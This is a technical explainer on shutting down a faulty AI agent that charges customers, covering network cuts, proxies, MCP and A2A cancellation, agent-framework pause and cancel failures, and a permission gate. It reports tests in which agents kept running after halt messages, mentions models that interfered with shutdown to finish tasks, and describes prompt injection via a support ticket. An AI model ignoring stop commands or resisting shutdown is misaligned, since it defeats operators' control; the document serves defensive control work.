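A firewall that drops a packet discards it without notifying either end. The sending machine gets no acknowledgment, so it treats the packet as lost and sends it again, doubling the wait each time. RFC 9293, the current TCP standard, recommends that a machine keep trying for at least 100 seconds before it closes the connection. By default, Linux retransmits up to 15 times and waits at least 924.6 seconds in total, a little over 15 minutes, according to its kernel documentation. On a fast connection, the first wait is 0.2 seconds, and the waits double until they reach a cap of 120 seconds.

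If someone lifts the network block after ten minutes, the agent's machine may still deliver a charge request that the harness wrote before the cut. Killing the harness in the meantime doesn't reliably prevent this, because Linux keeps trying to deliver a program's data for a minute or two after the program closes.

The delay can be longer if the payment company's machine has already acknowledged the request, because the agent's machine then has nothing to resend and just waits for the reply. TCP sets no limit on this wait unless the program has turned on keepalive probes, which test whether the other end is still there. RFC 9293 requires these probes to be off by default and, when a program turns them on, to start by default only after at least two hours of silence. By default, Linux waits two hours, sends nine probes 75 seconds apart, and drops the connection if none is answered, which takes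 about two hours and 11 minutes in total. Many harnesses set a much shorter timeout, after which they report an error or try again.

A firewall can instead reset the connection by sending a reset packet to one or both ends. A machine that receives this packet immediately closes the connection, discards any data it has not yet delivered and reports an error to the program, so no old request remains in its buffer to be sent when the block ends. Explicitly refusing a new connection also makes it certain, as mentioned earlier, that the request never arrived. A reset in the middle of an exchange leaves this uncertain, and sending one to the payment company doesn't cancel a charge.

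The disadvantage of a reset is that the harness reacts sooner. It may pass the error to the model, which may then look for another way to finish the task, whereas an agent still waiting for a reply may do nothing for a while. An attacker who controls the agent can also easily tell from a reset that somebody has noticed. The order agent's fault is a wrong price list, so a reset is the better choice there, as long as every other route is closed.

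The shop could also save evidence by dropping only outgoing packets. The harness couldn't send anything new, but it could still receive replies to requests that had reached the payment company before the cut. This is because a reply to a charge is typically a few kilobytes, and the payment company's machine can usually send that much before it needs an acknowledgment. This gives the shop much of the benefit of an agent that listens without sending, and it doesn't require the harness to obey a command. It does require a firewall that filters each direction separately, packet by packet, and the shop would have to test it beforehand.

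### Requests that a proxy already holds

An outbound proxy splits the path into two connections, one from the harness to the proxy and one from the proxy to the payment company. Isolating the agent's machine cuts only the first, so the proxy can still send any complete request it has already received.

A simple proxy relays traffic without decrypting it. It may have a little encrypted data in its buffer when the connection is cut, but it can't identify or repeat a request. A proxy that decrypts traffic, as a tool-call gateway normally does, can store a whole request while it waits for a free connection, or send it to a second server if the first doesn't respond.

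RFC 9110, the HTTP standard, forbids proxies from automatically retrying requests that could have a further effect if repeated, and a charge is normally such a request. In practice, a proxy's behavior depends on its settings. By default, the widely used proxy nginx reads the whole request before forwarding any of it. According to its documentation, once nginx has sent such a request to one server, it normally won't try another, but an administrator can enable these retries. If nginx detects that the client has closed the connection, by default it closes the connection to the receiving server too. A firewall that silently drops the agent's packets keeps nginx from detecting this, so dropping packets can let through a request that resetting the connection might have stopped.

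An operator can also release held requests by draining the proxy, which means letting it finish its open connections before it shuts down. Check Point's *Connection Draining in Cloud Firewall for AWS Auto Scaling Groups* describes this procedure for a gateway's machine. Draining is sensible for maintenance, but here it would send the wrong charges to the payment company.

The split also affects incoming work. Google Cloud uses proxies called load balancers to distribute incoming requests among servers. Its firewall rules control traffic between these load balancers and the servers behind them, but not what the load balancers accept from outside. If the order agent received its orders this way, customers could still submit them after the shop isolated the agent, so the shop would need to close the order page separately.

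### Where the six charges are

The harness marks a request as "sent" when it hands the data to the operating system, so a request marked "sent" could be in any of several different situations. Suppose the shop uses a proxy that decrypts traffic, and the six requests are in the positions shown below, which the shop doesn't know at the time. The last two columns compare a cut on the agent's side of the proxy with a cut on the payment company's side.

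| Position of the request | Number | Cut between agent and proxy | Cut between proxy and payment company |
|---|---|---|---|
| not yet sent, still in the machine's buffer | 1 | doesn't arrive, unless someone lifts the block while the machine is still trying | reaches the proxy and waits or fails there |
| received by the payment company but not processed | 2 | the company charges the customers, and the replies get as far as the proxy | the company charges the customers, and the replies don't arrive |
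| processed, with the reply lost | 2 | the customers have already paid | the customers have already paid |
| held by the proxy | 1 | the proxy sends it, and the company charges the customer | waits at the proxy and may go out when the link returns |

In the table, we assume that the payment company doesn't treat a lost connection as a cancellation, which is the safe assumption for the shop. A cut on the agent's side then leaves five customers charged a total of 400 euros. A cut on the far side leaves four customers charged a total of 320 euros, as long as nobody restores the link before clearing the proxy.

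Cutting the connection on the far side of the proxy prevents the fifth charge, but two replies then never reach the proxy, and its log contains nothing about them. If the shop cuts on the agent's side instead, the replies reach the proxy, and its log may show that those charges succeeded. If the proxy supports it, the best command is to stop forwarding requests, delete those it holds and continue to accept replies. This leaves four customers charged and preserves the two replies.

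Cutting access to the model would not affect any of the six charges. Whichever connection the shop cuts, it still has to look up the charges with the payment company and withdraw the payment key, because a copy of the agent on another machine could otherwise use it.

### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

Security companies now sell products that combine several of these cuts. CrowdStrike launched one, the AI Kill Switch, on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, its system for monitoring AI agents. The company says the product stops a running agent, prevents it from restarting on one or more chosen machines, and removes its access to the company network. An authorised administrator has to trigger it, and an audit trail records every action.

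CrowdStrike's AI gateway is a central control point for traffic between agents, models and other services. On 1 September, CrowdStrike (2026) described it as "pre-beta" and planned to release it in the fourth quarter. Two days later, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s Falcon Guardian shrinks an AI agent’s blast radius* (2026), chief product officer AJ Shipley said that the company had no kill switch, at least not in the form customers might expect.

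At launch, CrowdStrike's product stopped agents at the gateway, and the harness could presumably go on running behind it. CrowdStrike writes at the start of the launch announcement that a defender can terminate an agent "where it runs", which suggests that the product ends the process on the agent's own machine. But it later writes that the agent stops "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", the endpoint being that machine. DQ Channels also lists termination on the endpoint as the planned next step. CrowdStrike doesn't explain in the announcement how the product removes network access, including whether it ends established connections or only blocks new ones. A buyer should ask, because if it only blocks new ones, an agent with an open connection to a payment company could continue to use it.

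Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, raised a different objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He compared the kill switch to a brake, which "doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks the hard parts are knowing which agent to stop, stopping it in time and proving afterwards what it did.

CrowdStrike says that Falcon Guardian discovers agents on employees' computers and servers, including unapproved ones, and identifies who is using them. For supported agents, CrowdStrike says the product can also link a prompt to the resulting tool calls and actions on the machine. If that works as described, an investigator could trace a wrong charge back to the agent that made it. Neither Cybernews nor TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports a test of these claims.

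The objection is still serious for a shop that hasn't prepared. Suppose it runs five agents behind one proxy, all using the same payment key. The agents appear as one customer to the payment company and one address at the firewall, and about 133 more actions can happen during a ten-minute search for the right agent. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advised IT Brew's readers to inventory their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent's workload its own identity. An automatic trigger could also save time. TechRadar mentions a competing product from Trust3 AI that can stop an agent when its security score falls below a threshold, though such a trigger will sometimes stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. Without separate identities or a reliable trigger, the shop's safest choice is to cut off all five agents and work out afterwards which one was charging the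 wrong prices.

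## Remote work that continues after disconnection

If the shop cuts off all five agents, they can't send new requests, but the courier firm still has 12 bookings for 18:00. Each booking is what Zhu and Wang call a carrier, like the queued message in their example. The shop has to find each carrier and cancel it in the system that holds it.

### Eight kinds of carrier

| Carrier | How it can still cause an effect | Where to find it | How to cancel it |
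|---|---|---|---|
| remote task | another company's server keeps working on a job it has accepted | task numbers in the harness's records | send a cancel request, then check the result |
| child agent | a second agent continues with its own process and keys | process list, container platform, model provider's usage log | end its process, or ask whoever runs it |
| queued message | a worker program picks it up and acts on it | the queue's lists of waiting, in-progress and failed messages | pause the workers, then remove the message |
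| timer | a scheduler starts a job at a set time | scheduled jobs in each system | disable the job |
| webhook (a message that an outside service sends when something happens) | the shop's server receives it and starts new work | the webhook settings at each service | keep receiving the messages, but stop acting on them |
| reservation | the provider performs the service at the agreed time | bookings under the shop's account | cancel before the provider's deadline |
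| retry record | a restarted program repeats a failed action | pending attempts in the program's database | mark it as abandoned and keep it as evidence |
| delegated credential | whoever holds it can act for the agent | the issuer's list of active tokens | revoke it at the issuer |

Several of these carriers can stay inactive during a shutdown, then cause effects when somebody restarts a system. Amazon's queue service, SQS, keeps an unprocessed message for four days by default. If the shop stops its worker programs on Friday evening and restarts them on Monday morning, the programs will pick up the charges still queued from Friday. Some schedulers also run the jobs they missed while the machine was off.

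Killing a program can hand its work to another one. While a worker processes a message, SQS hides the message from other workers, by default for 30 seconds. If the worker dies before confirming that it finished, the message reappears and another worker can start on it. Child agents can also outlive the agent that started them, because a Linux process normally keeps running when its parent dies. Ending the whole container stops both.

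Refusing webhooks only postpones them, because the sender usually tries again. Stripe retries for up to three days. It is better for the shop's server to accept and record the messages without acting on them. Some may contain the outcome of the six unanswered charges.

### The 18:00 collection

One tool call can set up several actions that happen after the agent is disconnected. Suppose a shop cuts off its order agent at 17:00. When the agent booked a courier earlier, the same call added a job to the warehouse's scheduler to print the shipping labels at 17:15. It also registered a webhook, so the courier firm will notify the shop's website when the driver has the parcels, and the website will then email each customer that their parcel is on its way.

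If nobody intervenes, staff will pack 12 parcels, the driver will take them at 18:00, and 12 customers will get an email a few minutes later. For eight of them it will be the first email about the order.

The shop should cancel the bookings first, even though the label job runs earlier, because a printed label does little harm and a collected parcel is hard to get back. If the courier firm accepts cancellations until 17:30 and each one takes two minutes by phone, the shop has to start by 17:06.

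Cancelling the bookings also prevents the webhooks, since no driver will report a collection. But the label job still runs. If the shop forgets about it, staff may pack the parcels and leave them by the door, where the next day's driver may take them with the rest.

The shop can start looking for the bookings in the harness's records, but these may not include a booking whose confirmation never arrived. The courier firm's list of collections for the shop's account should include it. That list may also contain bookings made by staff or other agents, so the search is much quicker if each agent has its own account or puts its name on every booking.

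Developers can make such searches easier by having the harness record each carrier in a register, stored elsewhere, before creating it. If the process crashes between the two steps, the register lists a carrier that doesn't exist, which takes a minute to check. If the harness recorded the carrier after creating it, the same crash could leave a carrier that nobody knows about.

Once the shop has dealt with the urgent deadlines, it should stop whatever can create more carriers, such as child agents, timers and the programs that respond to webhooks. If it empties the queue first, a child agent can fill it again. After stopping these sources, the shop has to search again for anything that appeared in the meantime. Even if it finds nothing, the agent may still have authority, so the shop also has to check the receiving systems.

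### What a closed connection means in MCP

The protocol between the harness and the tool partly determines whether cutting a connection also cancels a remote task. Many harnesses use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The harness's MCP client sends tool calls to an MCP server, which passes them on to, for example, the payment company. Remote servers communicate over HTTP. A local server runs on the same machine as the harness and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio).

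In the 2025-06-18 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a lost connection did not count as a cancellation. *Transports*, a page from a later draft, keeps that rule because connections can fail at any time, so a client that wants to cancel should send an explicit message. The rule suited the design of the time, in which a server could deliberately close a connection while still working, to avoid holding it open, and the client could reconnect and collect the messages it had missed.

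The Model Context Protocol changed its rule in the revision dated 2026-07-28, and a server that communicates over HTTP must now treat a client's disconnection as cancellation of the request (Model Context Protocol, *Cancellation*, 2026). The reason is that each request has its own response stream, so it is clear which request a closed stream belongs to (Model Context Protocol, *Streamable HTTP*, 2026). Model Context Protocol (2026) fixed the text of the release candidate on 21 May, and Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* (2026) confirms that the final version was released. Developers could easily miss the change, because Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the end of sessions and of resumable streams but not the new meaning of a disconnection.

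| | HTTP, 2025 revisions | HTTP, 2026-07-28 revision | stdio |
|---|---|---|---|
| closing the connection | doesn't cancel the request | cancels the request | tells the server to exit |
| how the client cancels one request | explicit message | closes the response stream | explicit message |
| a reply lost with the connection | the client may be able to reconnect and collect it | the client must send a new request | the client can send the request again |

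The new rule doesn't guarantee that the work stops. A server *must* treat the closed stream as a cancellation, but it only *should* stop the work "as soon as practical". In specifications of this kind, "should" allows exceptions for good reasons. Suppose the MCP server has already forwarded a charge to the payment company when the harness disconnects. The server can stop waiting for the answer, but that doesn't withdraw the charge. The revision also forbids the server to send any further messages about the request, so the harness can't learn from that connection whether the customer paid.

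Explicit cancellation messages have the same weakness. The client sends the request's ID and optionally a reason, and the server doesn't acknowledge the message. The server may ignore it if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it. The server may also have sent its reply before the cancellation arrives. The Model Context Protocol advises clients to ignore a reply that arrives after a cancellation, but a harness should at least record it, since it may be the only local evidence that a charge went through.

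Cancellation on disconnect also depends on the server detecting that the connection has closed, so a firewall that drops packets instead of resetting the connection can delay cancellation by many minutes. Any proxy between the client and the server must also close its own connection to the server. An organization that relies on this cancellation has to test it through the same firewall and proxy that it would use in an emergency.

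### Repeated requests and older connections

Under the 2026-07-28 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a brief network fault cancels requests just as a deliberate cut does. If a response stream breaks, the client must send the request again with a new request number. This rule presumably applies only to clients that still want the result, but a harness that follows it literally will repeat its charges when the connection returns.

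Suppose the six unanswered charges went through an MCP server, and four had reached the payment company before the cut. If the harness sends all six again, at least four customers pay twice, or 320 euros too much in total. An idempotency key, which lets the payment company recognise a repeated request, would prevent this if the harness sent each charge with the same key both times. MCP's request number can't serve as this key because it changes when the harness sends the request again. The shop should therefore stop the harness before restoring the connection.

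The old rule is also still in use. MCP's official software development kit for TypeScript, a library for building clients and servers, doesn't use the new revision unless a developer turns it on. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a client on an older connection still cancels by sending a message. If the shop cuts such a connection at the firewall, the message can't get out, so the server receives no instruction to stop.

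An operator therefore needs to know in advance which revision each connection uses. Under the new revision, every HTTP request carries the revision's date in a header, where a gateway can record it. A header also carries the tool's name, so the gateway can distinguish a charge from a status query without reading the request body.

### Shutting down a local server

MCP has no special shutdown message for a local server. Instead, Model Context Protocol's *stdio* recommends three steps:

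1. The client closes the server's input.
2. The client waits for the server to exit.
3. If the server doesn't exit within a reasonable time, the client terminates it by force.

On Linux and similar systems, the third step is usually to send the signal SIGTERM, which lets a program clean up before it exits, and then SIGKILL, which ends it immediately. An earlier version of the Model Context Protocol recommended the same order. Windows doesn't have these signals, so closing the input is the only graceful method that works everywhere.

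The operator has to decide what counts as a reasonable time. The order agent's payment server might get ten seconds, enough to receive and record most replies. A server that only forwards status queries needs almost no time.

If the harness crashes, the operating system normally closes its end of the connection, and a correctly written server exits. A server that ignores the closed input keeps running, so the operator should check the process list for it. A hung harness is worse because the input stays open and nothing sends a cancellation, so the operator has to end both the harness and the server.

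The operator should stop the harness before killing the payment server, or stop both in the same command. The client should restart a server that exits unexpectedly, and it can then retry the lost requests. A killed server looks like a crashed one to the client, so the harness may start a new server within seconds and send the wrong charges again.

### Handlers that kept running

A handler is the code that a server runs for a request. In *Request handlers not cancelled when transport connection closes unexpectedly*, posted on the software site GitHub, aramesh7 reported that when a client timed out and disconnected, the TypeScript SDK cleaned up its records of expected responses but let running handlers finish. Those handlers wasted computing time and calls to outside services, which for the shop could include a charge.

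This behaviour didn't clearly break the rules at the time, since a server wasn't supposed to treat a disconnection as a cancellation. Under the 2026-07-28 revision, it would go against the instruction to stop work as soon as practical if it happened over HTTP.

On 2 August 2025, alasano (2025) proposed a repair, *Fix connection closure handling in Protocol and InMemoryTransport*, that would make the SDK send an abort signal to every active handler when a connection closes. A reviewer welcomed it on 18 August and asked for tests of the abort function, and the proposal was still open then. It is not clear whether the SDK's developers ever adopted this repair or another one. Releasebot's *MCP TypeScript SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which covers versions released between 28 September and 5 October 2026, doesn't mention the fault.

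The shop can check whether a handler keeps running after a disconnect in its own version by using a harmless test tool that waits 30 seconds and then writes a line to a file. If the shop disconnects after five seconds and the line still appears, the handler kept running. The test should cover each way the shop might disconnect. It should also cover the real tools, because an abort signal in TypeScript doesn't force code to stop, and each handler has to check for the signal or pass it on.

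### Cancelling long tasks

MCP has an optional Tasks extension for tool calls that take too long for a client to wait, first introduced as an experimental feature in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The server immediately returns an identifier for the task, called a handle, and continues the work in the background. The client can use the handle to check the task's status (`tasks/get`), supply further input (`tasks/update`) or request cancellation (`tasks/cancel`).

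The new rule about disconnection therefore doesn't help with such a task, because the original request ended when the server returned the handle, leaving the client no response stream to close. The client declares that it supports the extension, and the server determines which calls become tasks. The same "book courier" call might stop when the connection closes on one server but keep running on another.

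If the shop kills the harness and the task's handle existed only in the harness's memory, Model Context Protocol offers no way to find the task again. The experimental version had a command for listing tasks, but it was removed because, without sessions, a server can't safely limit the list to the caller's own tasks. The harness should save every handle outside its own process as soon as it receives one. If a handle is lost, the shop has to ask the company that runs the server about the task.

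The TypeScript SDK was also late to support cancellation. It rejected `tasks/cancel` on connections that used the new revision until version 2.3.0, which Releasebot dates to 2 October 2026. Developers still have to register a server-side handler for the command.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, serves a similar purpose between agents, which may belong to different organisations. One agent gives another a task and receives an identifier for it. As with MCP tasks, the work can continue when the connection breaks, and the first agent can reconnect to follow its progress. A2A's version 1.0 does have a command for listing tasks, which makes it easier to recover from a lost identifier.

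A2A explicitly treats cancellation as a request. The other agent tries to cancel the task, but it may fail because the work has finished or has reached a stage where it can't be cancelled. Even a status of "cancelled" doesn't mean that everything the task started has stopped. Similarly, the experimental version of MCP tasks required a cancelled task to keep that status even if the work behind it ran to completion.

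Suppose the courier firm takes bookings through its own A2A agent. The shop sends the cancellations at 17:05, and by 17:06 all 12 tasks have the status "cancelled". But the firm's agent may have passed the bookings to a separate route-planning system before it stopped. The shop should look up the 12 collections in the firm's booking system and phone about any that are still there, while the firm still accepts cancellations.

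## Pausing and cancelling inside the agent software

The shop's own agent software has stop functions too. For each run (one execution of the agent on a task), most agent frameworks offer an approval pause, which holds the run until a person approves or rejects an action; a cancel function, which ends it early; and a timeout, which ends it after a set time. These functions control the harness's own work, unlike the cancellation messages in MCP and A2A, which go to someone else's server.

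An operator could also ignore all three functions and simply tell the agent to stop.

### Telling the agent to stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this on agents that were checking a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs. After an agent's first or second command, a halt message told it to issue no further commands and report what it had done. The message appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a separate message in the conversation, with 20 trials for each placement. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

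None of the 40 agents stopped when a message asked them to halt. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the check. The message's placement affected only whether they mentioned it. No agent mentioned it when it was in the command output, but all 20 did when it was in the conversation, though they tended to finish the job first.

Munirathinam repeated the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the message in the command output, and it stopped in 16 of 20 trials. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none of 20. Gemini finished the check in all ten trials without a halt message, so the message caused it to stop. The samples are small, the task was short and harmless, and newer models have since replaced all three, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave. But the rates differ too much between models for an operator to assume that an agent will obey.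 In other tests that Munirathinam cites, some models interfered with a shutdown to finish their task, so a stop should not depend on the model's cooperation.

A model that ignores a halt message in tool output may be working correctly. Attackers plant instructions in web pages and emails that agents read, a technique called prompt injection, so a well-designed agent should treat such text as data rather than as instructions to follow. A genuine halt message in tool output looks much like a planted one, so the agent may ignore it too.

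The harness, rather than the model, can act on the halt message. Munirathinam wrote an interceptor that scans every tool result for the halt marker and ends the agent's loop as soon as it finds one. In a simulated task with six models, it stopped all 120 runs that contained a halt message and none of the 60 that didn't. When the message was only a request to the model, 28 of 120 runs stopped, and 20 of those were Gemini's. The interceptor's perfect score follows from its design, so it is evidence that the code works but not evidence about the models. A customer could also stop the shop's agent by pasting the marker into an order note. Sending the stop command directly to the harness over an authenticated connection avoids that problem.

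Ending the loop stops the model from requesting anything new, but the harness may still be running tool calls it has already started.

### What operators expect

According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to the company's framework, a run "pauses until you approve or reject it" when a tool call needs approval. Instead of running the tool, the framework records the request and returns the run's saved state. The application then approves or rejects the request and resumes the same run. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes approvals as "run-wide", meaning a request from a nested agent also reaches the top-level run. LangChain writes that a function in its LangGraph framework can "pause graph execution at specific points". An operator could easily conclude from any of these descriptions that nothing more happens until someone decides.

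Khan turned that expectation into four conditions for the actions that an operator wants to control:

- No such action happens between the pause and the decision.
- A rejected action never happens.
- Resuming a run doesn't repeat an action.
- Once the software has reported a cancellation or timeout, no further action from that run happens.

No framework formally guarantees all of this. Khan calls the shortfall a mismatch between what the functions appear to guarantee and what they do, and leaves the maintainers to decide which cases are bugs.

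Khan tested these conditions with scripts in which each "action" added a line to a log, recording when and how often it happened. Because the tests used no model, any failure must come from the framework. The table gives the results for the versions Khan tested in mid-2026.

| Framework | Parallel action during a pause | Action repeated after resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
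|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | yes | yes | yes, in a worker thread | yes |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes, in a worker thread | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes, in a worker thread | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes, in a worker thread | no |
| CrewAI | has no approval before an action | not tested | yes, in a worker thread | yes, but it reports the timeout only afterwards |

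### Actions beside the one awaiting approval

Suppose the order agent requests two actions in the same turn: a 400-euro refund, which needs the manager's approval, and an email telling the customer that the refund is on its way. The framework runs both tool calls at once to save time. The approval requirement pauses the refund, but the email belongs to a separate branch of work and goes out while the manager is still reading the request. If the manager then rejects the refund, the customer already has a written promise of it.

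Khan found this failure in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. The manager can't prevent it by deciding quickly, because the email goes out before the framework returns control to the program that could deliver a decision. In one demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. Pauses of up to two seconds made no difference.

The failure has a clear boundary, at least in LangGraph. That framework divides a workflow into steps and runs everything that is ready in a step at the same time. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows, each with three to eight parts, one approval and one to three actions, and ran them:

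| Position of the action | Happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| same step as the approval | 577 of 577 |
| parallel branch, but a later step | 0 of 331 |
| dependent on the approval | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph lets the current step finish and then doesn't start another. A developer can therefore hold back the email by making it depend on the approved refund, or at least by putting it in a later step. Requiring approval for the email should also work, although the manager then has two things to approve. These options are easiest when the developer fixes the order of the work in advance. If the model decides which tools to call together, the developer has to anticipate the combinations.

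### Actions that run again after a pause

Actions repeat because of how LangGraph resumes after a pause. Its workflows consist of nodes, which are blocks of ordinary code, and a node can pause partway through. According to LangChain, when the manager answers, LangGraph restarts the node from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs again.

If one node charges a customer 80 euros and then asks the manager to approve a special delivery, the approval triggers a second charge. LangChain documents this behaviour and tells developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node, or to make them safe to repeat. It also recommends rechecking prices and stock after a long pause, since a run can wait indefinitely.

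The separate node helps because LangGraph saves completed nodes. In Khan's random workflows, the node with the approval ran again in all 1,000 cases, but every completed action in another node ran only once. LlamaIndex and the Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoided the repetition in the tests because they keep completed work when they resume.

### Actions after a cancellation or timeout

Whether cancellation works can depend on how a developer wrote the tool. Python can interrupt a function written in its asynchronous style at any point where the function waits for something. A function that blocks while it waits has no such points, so a framework typically runs it in a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same program. If someone cancels the run, the framework stops waiting for the thread, but the thread keeps running.

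Suppose the charging tool spends 12 seconds fetching an exchange rate before it sends the charge. The shop cancels the run after five seconds and sees a confirmation. Seven seconds later, the tool's thread gets the exchange rate and sends the charge. Unlike a request that was already on its way to the payment company when the shop cancelled, this one leaves the shop's machine after the shop believes the agent has stopped.

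Khan found that in all five Python frameworks, a tool running in a worker thread can continue after the run is cancelled. Asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. In JavaScript, even asynchronous code continued, because the language can't interrupt a pending operation from outside. A developer can reduce the risk by having the tool check whether the run still has permission just before it sends a charge. An operator can also kill the whole process, which ends its threads, although the operating system may still deliver data the threads had already handed to it.

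Timeouts often fail for the same reason: the deadline ends the wait, but the work continues. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run in the tested versions, so Khan set one with Python's own functions, as a developer would have to. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the work had finished, and reported a timeout only after the action had happened.

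OpenAI's framework handles timeouts more carefully. It doesn't let developers set a timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, so they learn about the problem while building the agent. LlamaIndex also passed the timeout test.

### Temporal

One response to these failures is to use software built for long-running work, such as Temporal. Temporal records the result of each completed step, called an activity, in a history. If the program crashes, Temporal reruns the workflow code but uses the recorded results instead of repeating completed activities.

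Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal, with its automatic retries turned off so that they couldn't cause repetitions. An action before an approval ran only once, even when Khan shut down the program and made a new one replay the whole history. The other three failures remained:

- While one branch waited for approval, a parallel activity still carried out its action. Temporal doesn't claim otherwise, so this isn't a broken promise.
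- A blocking activity completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. The same activity stopped cleanly when it sent regular heartbeats, because Temporal uses them to tell an activity about a cancellation.
- An activity that outlived its deadline still carried out its action afterwards.

Adopting Temporal would therefore protect the shop from duplicates caused by replaying finished steps. For cancellation to work, the developers would have to add heartbeats to every slow activity and stop the activity when a heartbeat reports a cancellation. They would also need a separate way to hold back parallel actions while an approval is pending.

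### How often this happens

To find out whether models trigger the failure with parallel actions, Khan wrote ten tasks and counted how often a model requested a consequential action and a harmless lookup in the same turn. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it requested the consequential action, Llama 3.3 70B in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in none.

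Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran each one 300 times across the three tasks most likely to cause the problem. An action happened during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. Whenever a model made the combined request, the action went through.

That last result depends on Khan's workflow, which put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on the branch beside it. If a developer attaches the approval to the consequential tool, as in OpenAI's example, the framework should hold that call, and only the lookup should run during the pause. The 215 cases confirm that LangGraph doesn't hold back an action on a neighbouring branch, but the danger is smaller than they suggest for an application that requires approval for every consequential tool.

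Two consequential actions in one turn are more worrying, because the developer may require approval for only one of them. Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that each needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team. The model requested both actions in the same turn in all 500 runs. These tasks make that behaviour likely, but "refund the customer and send an email" is an ordinary request in a shop.

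Models behaved more cautiously on τ-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations in retail and air travel. GPT-4o and Claude often looked things up in parallel but usually made changes one at a time. In 71 turns that included a change, neither model also did a lookup. GPT-4o made several changes at once in nine of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did. Models often have the chance to combine changes, since 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two. The main safeguard against the failure is therefore the models' habit of working sequentially, which could change with the next model or a setting that encourages parallel calls.

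An attacker can also undermine that habit. Khan planted an instruction in a support ticket to issue a refund, and the models produced the risky combination in 121 of 400 runs, 95 of them with GPT-4o.

Reports from actual users are scarcer. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures in three projects' issue trackers. Six concerned repeated work, five parallel pauses and two cancellation. None described an action that went through while someone was deciding whether to approve another, though operators might not notice such a case.

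### SoundGate

Khan argues that a framework running several branches at once has three options. It can make all consequential branches wait for the approval, let some act early, or require each one to get permission from a separate component just before acting. A framework could include such a component, but Khan built one as a separate program, SoundGate, so that operators don't have to wait for several projects to fix their code.

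A short piece of code around each tool, 22 lines in Python, contacts the gate before the tool acts. It sends the name of the run, a key for the action, such as "refund order 4711", and a note of whether the action needs approval. The tool proceeds only if the gate releases the action. The gate follows four rules:

1. Hold an action that needs approval until someone decides.
2. Never release an action that someone has rejected.
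3. Release each action only once per run.
4. After a run is cancelled, refuse all its further actions and drop those on hold.

In the earlier example, the 12-second delay no longer matters. The thread still gets its exchange rate, but its next action must pass through the gate, which blocks it because the shop has cancelled the run. In Khan's live tests, routing every action through the gate reduced the number of actions during a pause from 215 to zero, and the gate also blocked the failures in the other frameworks.

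The rules leave some work to the developer. SoundGate holds individual actions and doesn't pause the run, so it would release the refund email at once unless the developer had marked emails as needing approval. The third rule fails if the software creates a new key for each attempt, because the gate can't detect the repetition. If two different refunds share a key, the gate refuses the second.

A release also doesn't prove that the action happened. If the harness crashes after the gate releases a charge but before the request leaves, a retry with the same key counts as a duplicate and the customer never pays. If the shop cancels the run after the release, the charge may still go ahead. The six unanswered charges would remain unanswered with SoundGate, because the gate would have released them before the harness sent them. Refunds and courier cancellations need a new run, since the gate refuses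 everything from the cancelled one.

The gate adds little delay. In 20 simulated retail conversations, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. The conversations took about 37 seconds. In a separate test on Khan's workstation, the gate wrote each decision to disk before answering, so that the record would survive a crash. This took about ten milliseconds with one client. With 128 clients, the gate handled almost 12,000 actions per second, far more than the order agent in the earlier calculation, which sends 20 actions in 90 seconds.

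A larger drawback is that the agent can't act when the gate is down, because the code around each tool must then block its use. That is probably the right choice for a shop that takes payments, but the program that issues refunds after a shutdown shouldn't depend on the same gate. An action awaiting approval can also stay on hold indefinitely. Khan tested an additional program that automatically rejects a held action after a set time.

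Khan checked the gate's logic with several formal methods and found errors that earlier tests had missed, including one that could release an action twice. The checks cover a model of the gate's rules more fully than the running program. Khan designed both the tests of the frameworks and the remedy, so the most useful new evidence would come from someone else using the gate in a real application.

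### Every action has to pass through the gate

All these results depend on what security engineers call complete mediation, which means the gate must check every consequential action before it happens. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool's actions bypass the gate. Khan provides a program that searches code for such omissions, but it can miss calls that the software constructs while running and calls inside third-party libraries.

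For network traffic, an administrator can enforce the condition through the operating system by restricting the tool's process so it can reach only the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it, instead of silently charging customers. Khan tested this restriction with all five Python frameworks. Actions that don't use the network, such as writing to a shared folder that another program reads, need separate restrictions.

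However, a tool that can reach only the gate can't send the released charges. SoundGate only gives permission, and the tool has to contact the payment company itself. This problem didn't arise in Khan's tests because they used harmless local actions, but the shop would need another program outside the restriction to send the charges. That program would hold the payment key, so a hijacked agent couldn't read it.

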